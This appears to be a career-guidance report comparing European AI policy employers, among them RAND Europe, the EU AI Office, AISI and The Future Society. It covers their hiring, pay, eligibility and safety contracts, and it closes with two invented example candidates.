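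The search for the frontier AI team leader took longer. RAND Europe was already advertising the post around New Year and accepted applications until 30 April. It may have struggled to find someone with the right mix of research, management and fundraising experience. A candidate for a junior post should ask who now leads the team, since that person will have a large say in its projects and funding.

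RAND Europe hires more people than the May count suggests. Its staff grew by 18 in the year to September 2025, so it must have hired 18 people plus replacements for anyone who left. But those hires were spread across every subject and the support departments, so it is unwise to build a career plan around a frontier AI post opening in a particular month.

### Where staff come from and where they go

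Several of RAND Europe's AI researchers had worked on AI or technology policy before they joined. Afek Shamir, the analyst who co-wrote the AGI report, took a master's in public policy at the London School of Economics and interned at the Tony Blair Institute, according to CSaP. He then worked at the Brussels think tank Pour Demain through the Talos Fellowship, a programme for people starting careers in European AI policy, according to his contributor biography at Tech Policy Press.

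Paul Khullar took a more technical route. He has a master's in artificial intelligence from the University of St Andrews and was a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, before becoming an analyst at RAND Europe. His Tech Policy Press profile describes his work as AI policy and quantitative research, mainly in SET.

Shyam Krishna, the research leader who spoke at the infrastructure conference, was also previously at the Turing Institute. He had worked for UNESCO too, and his earlier career included engineering and business analytics, according to RegHorizon's *Shyam Krishna*. He has a doctorate in critical data studies and information systems. He has advised governments in several countries, which fits the requirements for his grade and is well beyond what a new graduate could offer.

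These examples suggest that a fellowship or a research job elsewhere is a useful first step, even for an analyst post. They don't show that it is necessary, because people with published biographies are more likely to have had interesting careers, and a research assistant hired straight from a master's might not have a biography.

There is less evidence about where people go afterwards. Michael Aird was an associate director of CAST and a member of SET, according to Boston University AI Safety & Alignment's *Careers and Projects with Michael Aird*. He now leads AI grantmaking at Longview, a RAND donor, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Michael Aird*. He had already co-founded an AI policy institute and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so a junior analyst shouldn't expect to follow the same path.

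The best-known move into an EU institution is Jan Brauner's. He was the first member of the EU AI Office's safety unit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that he came from Oxford and RAND, but doesn't specify which part of RAND. It could have been the American organisation, so his move is not evidence that RAND Europe leads to the AI Office. He had a doctorate from Oxford, where he worked in a machine-learning group from 2019 to 2024, according to OATML's *Jan Brauner*. His Oxford background may have mattered more to the AI Office than his time at RAND.

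RAND's claim that former staff have moved to the AI Office and AISI is therefore plausible, but RAND gives no numbers, and the claim also covers its American offices. A few known careers can't show what share of RAND Europe's analysts move into government or how long that takes. An applicant could learn more by asking the team what its last five leavers are doing now.

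## The case for other employers, and what the choice turns on

Someone who hopes to end up at the AI Office or AISI could also try to start there. Both offer things that RAND Europe can't, as do advocacy groups such as The Future Society (TFS), a non-profit that works on AI governance in Europe and the United States.

### Enforcing the law at the EU AI Office

Unlike RAND Europe, which can advise a regulator, the AI Office can make companies act. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents and access to general-purpose models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

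In July, the European Commission invited applications for about 40 jobs at the AI Office in 2027. All are for contract agents, who work on fixed-term contracts outside the permanent civil service. According to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), technology specialists may design and run tests of AI models, investigate possible breaches of the AI Act alongside lawyers, and deal directly with companies. An analyst at RAND Europe might study the same risks but would rarely see the evidence that a company must give its regulator.

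People who join the AI Office can still do research. In February, its staff and the Commission's Joint Research Centre published a paper in *Science* on how AI evaluations can provide useful information about risks without becoming too burdensome (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026).

A common argument for joining the EU institutions early is that the first staff shape how an office works, and that moving between institutions later is easy. The argument was stronger in 2024, when the Commission was still setting up the AI Office. It still has some force because the AI Office has had its full powers for only four months, and 40 recruits would be a large addition to its staff of just over 140. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission gave that staff figure to a member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI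 Office...*. More than 40 of the staff work in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds.

### Testing models at AISI

AISI's main attraction is that its researchers test advanced models themselves and see information that companies don't publish. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on how AISI and the AI Office could cooperate, treats AISI's handling of companies' proprietary information as a basic difference from the AI Office, which is a regulator. Because AISI has no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce, its staff can concentrate on understanding models, but they can't fine a developer if they find a serious problem.

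AISI is also larger. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, Transformer reports. At least two AI Office staff joined AISI in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from AISI to the AI Office, so a first job at either can lead to the other, at least for EU citizens.

### Advocacy groups, think tanks and consultancies

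The Future Society (TFS) decides what policies it wants and argues for them. In August 2026, it was recruiting for its European team at three grades. According to its *AI Governance Roles, European Team* (2026), analysts help with research and reports, but they also draft submissions to regulators, help build coalitions and attend meetings. The work suits people who already know what they want governments to do. TFS can push the same proposal for years, whereas a RAND Europe project usually ends when the client gets its report.

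The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), an established Brussels think tank, may suit someone interested in EU policy well beyond AI. Its selection process includes a telephone call, a panel interview and practical tests, such as drafting a document. Finding a suitable vacancy is difficult. In summer 2026, CEPS was advertising for a membership coordinator and for interns in climate policy and partnerships, but not for an AI researcher.

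Technopolis, a consultancy, is more like RAND Europe because clients commission its studies. It has also worked more closely with the AI Office. It helped prepare the code of practice for general-purpose AI and now has one of the office's safety contracts, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

### Pay

TFS pays new analysts more than RAND Europe's starting salary for senior analysts. The table uses the exchange rates in Transformer's 2025 article, about €1.14 to the pound.

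| Job | Starting salary before tax | Location |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Europe research analyst | About €38,000 | Cambridge |
| RAND Europe senior research analyst | About €47,000 | Cambridge |
| TFS analyst | €53,900 | Remote in Europe, or Brussels |
| TFS associate | €69,500 | Remote in Europe, or Brussels |
| TFS senior associate | €91,500 | Remote in Europe, or Brussels |
| EU AI Office, various posts (2025) | About €46,500 to €101,500 | Brussels |

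The grades don't match exactly, but the pay gap is too big to be due to job titles. TFS typically looks for up to two years' experience in an analyst, two to five in an associate and at least five in a senior associate. It says it doesn't negotiate pay individually, so a candidate can take the pay figures literally.

Tax makes the AI Office more attractive than it looks in the table. Commission staff pay tax to the EU institutions, which Transformer describes as minimal. Some also receive expatriation and family allowances, according to a European Commission (2026) advertisement for an AI policy job in its research department. A TFS analyst in Brussels would normally pay Belgian income tax, which is high. Even a job near the bottom of the AI Office's range could therefore leave someone with more to spend than a TFS analyst.

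AISI can pay more than the civil service usually does, according to Transformer. It probably pays technical staff more than RAND Europe does, but an applicant can check this against a current advert. None of these employers can match the pay at the leading AI companies.

### Who can apply, and how long it takes

Only EU citizens can work at the AI Office. Contract agents also need thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of another. They must pass CAST, the EU's standard multiple-choice test for contract staff (unrelated to RAND's centre of the same name), but only need to register for it before applying.

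The current recruitment round is also less open to policy graduates than it looks, because it has no general policy category. The European Commission is recruiting technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology specialists can include social scientists who study AI's effects on society, and people with forecasting experience. Legal officers need a law degree and at least two years' relevant experience. A policy graduate with no specialism would have had a better chance in December 2024, when the AI Office was recruiting policy officers, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024).

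That announcement also shows how slowly the AI Office can hire. It was still recruiting technology specialists and administrative assistants nine months after it first advertised for them. In 2025, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

The latest round may be slow too. Applications closed on 8 September 2026 for jobs that will open during 2027, and the Commission can postpone or cancel those jobs if the budget falls short. It will keep the applications and search them whenever a post opens. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend up to six years in total. The research department's advert also lists a nine-month probation for graduate-level contract agents.

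TFS planned to move much faster. It closed applications on 19 September and hoped to have people start in November, after a work test, three interviews and reference checks. It can't sponsor visas, so applicants need the right to work in the country where they live.

AISI is the most open to foreigners, at least on paper. It has said it can work with "nearly all nationalities" in many technical roles. That isn't a promise to sponsor every visa, and it doesn't cover policy roles, so applicants should check both points.

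People who already have a career in another field can also apply to a Talos Network scheme that offers training, mentoring and placements in European AI policy. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Policy Leaders Programme* lists pay of €5,000 a month and a deadline of 6 December 2026. Participants can do the initial online training alongside a full-time job.

### Who chooses the question

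A client may leave out the question that commissioned researchers care about most. For example, a ministry that wants to monitor AI in power stations might not pay for a study of whether power stations should use AI at all. TFS can ask that question and campaign on the answer.

But TFS has more of this freedom than its junior staff do. One of its application questions asked candidates to assume that the final goal of governing frontier AI is an international agency that enforces safe development and prohibits unsafe training, and to explain how the EU could contribute. This may only have been an exercise, but someone who thinks such an agency would be a mistake would probably be unhappy there. TFS also has to raise money, and its associates may have to help with grant proposals.

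The best reply for RAND Europe is that a client already wants the research. AISI paid for a way to monitor AI in infrastructure because it had a use for one, whereas an advocacy group must first persuade officials to take an interest. A client can still ignore a report, so this advantage is limited. It matters most to people who haven't yet decided which policies they support, because they can learn what officials need without defending a position.

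### Who won the AI Office's safety contracts

Researchers can also work on EU enforcement from outside the Commission. In 2025, the AI Office put out a tender worth €9.08 million for help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. It divided the work into six contracts, or lots, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* explains. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post that encouraged AI safety groups to apply for EU money, lists the values of the first three.

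| Subject of the lot | Known contractors |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (€1.8m) | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
| Cyberattacks (€2m) | Unclear |
| Loss of control over AI (€1.8m) | Probably METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI |
| Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; leader unclear |
| Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark |
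| Software for testing AI agents | Unclear |

The first lot is the best documented. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists all the partners and mentions the manipulation work. The entry on loss of control is less certain. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026) reports from procurement records that METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI won Commission contracts in late 2025. The contracts' subject and timing fit the tender, but the newspaper doesn't name it.

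This work is close to enforcement. In the European Commission's 2025 tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the AI Office asked contractors to hold workshops with its staff, describe how each risk could arise, and propose thresholds for concern. They would also build tests that only the Commission could use, carry out complex studies on request, and brief officials regularly on new models and incidents. FAR.AI expects its work to take three years, and Technopolis's contract runs to the end of 2028.

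RAND Europe isn't among the known contractors, but it could have a role in one of the other lots. The most plausible is the one on cyberattacks, because the AI Office wanted "uplift studies" and RAND has run a large one for AISI. RAND is also linked indirectly through METR, its partner on the Canary project. Still, on the public evidence, Technopolis or one of the specialised non-profits is a better choice for someone who wants to help enforce the AI Act from outside.

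Those non-profits also compete with RAND Europe elsewhere. AISI paid SaferAI about £64,000 for a review in October 2025 without holding a competition, on the grounds that only one supplier could do the work (Find a Tender). SecureBio had already won a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). People can therefore do AI research for governments outside a large general research institute, and a client can value deep knowledge of one risk more than a famous name.

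### If AI advances quickly

RAND Europe gives new researchers broad training in reviewing evidence, writing proposals and managing projects, but they may need several years to gain much influence. Starting there makes more sense if the important decisions about AI are spread over the next few decades than if governments will make many of them before 2030.

RAND's own research gives some reason to worry about this. Negele and colleagues proposed a preparedness report and wanted it within six months if possible, because AGI might arrive by 2030 and an early report would leave more time to act. Someone who joined RAND Europe in 2027 would have only about three years' experience by 2030.

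Fast progress in AI also changes which skills are worth learning. Language models can already do much of the transcription, literature searching and first drafting that research assistants do, so a few years' practice at these tasks is worth less than it was. Knowing how officials make decisions and having their trust should stay valuable for longer. A junior job that involves plenty of contact with officials is therefore better than one spent mostly on background research, whoever the employer is.

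Even on a short timeline, taking a good job now and continuing to apply would usually be better than waiting for the AI Office. Someone who turns down a job in early 2027 and then waits until December for a contract there has lost most of a year. If progress is slower, the broad training becomes more valuable again, especially as an AI Office contract agent may have to find another job after six years.

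### Two candidates

Marta is an invented candidate from Portugal. She has a master's in public policy, speaks Portuguese and English, and has done one internship. She can't program.

She meets the AI Office's citizenship and language rules, but has missed the September deadline and doesn't fit any of the job categories well. The Commission has too few staff from some countries, including Portugal, and encourages their citizens to apply, but doesn't reserve jobs for them. She could register for the contract staff test now and apply for a Blue Book traineeship, the Commission's paid five-month internship. A permanent move to the AI Office looks more realistic after two or three years' work.

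TFS would be a good first employer if it opens another hiring round. She has the right amount of experience for an analyst job, could work in Brussels without a permit, and would earn far more than a new analyst at RAND Europe. The main question is whether she agrees with TFS enough to argue for its positions every day. If she doesn't, or is undecided, RAND Europe would be the better choice, preferably in Brussels or The Hague, since she would generally need a visa for Cambridge.

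Arjun, another invented example, is an Indian computer scientist in London. He has a master's degree and two years' experience as a software engineer, and his visa depends on his employer.

He can't join the AI Office because he isn't an EU citizen, and TFS can't sponsor him. AISI should be his first choice because it needs technical staff, may be able to hire him despite his nationality, and would let him test advanced models directly. He should ask about visa sponsorship and security clearance before spending much time on an application.

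RAND Europe's frontier AI and data science jobs in Cambridge are his best alternative. He would have to ask about sponsorship there too. An analyst's starting salary may be too low for a Skilled Worker visa, so he might need a more senior post. He could also look at GovAI, a research organisation in Britain, where he might be able to work on the AI Office's contract without being an EU citizen. If he later gets a visa that doesn't depend on his employer, he could apply to TFS as well.
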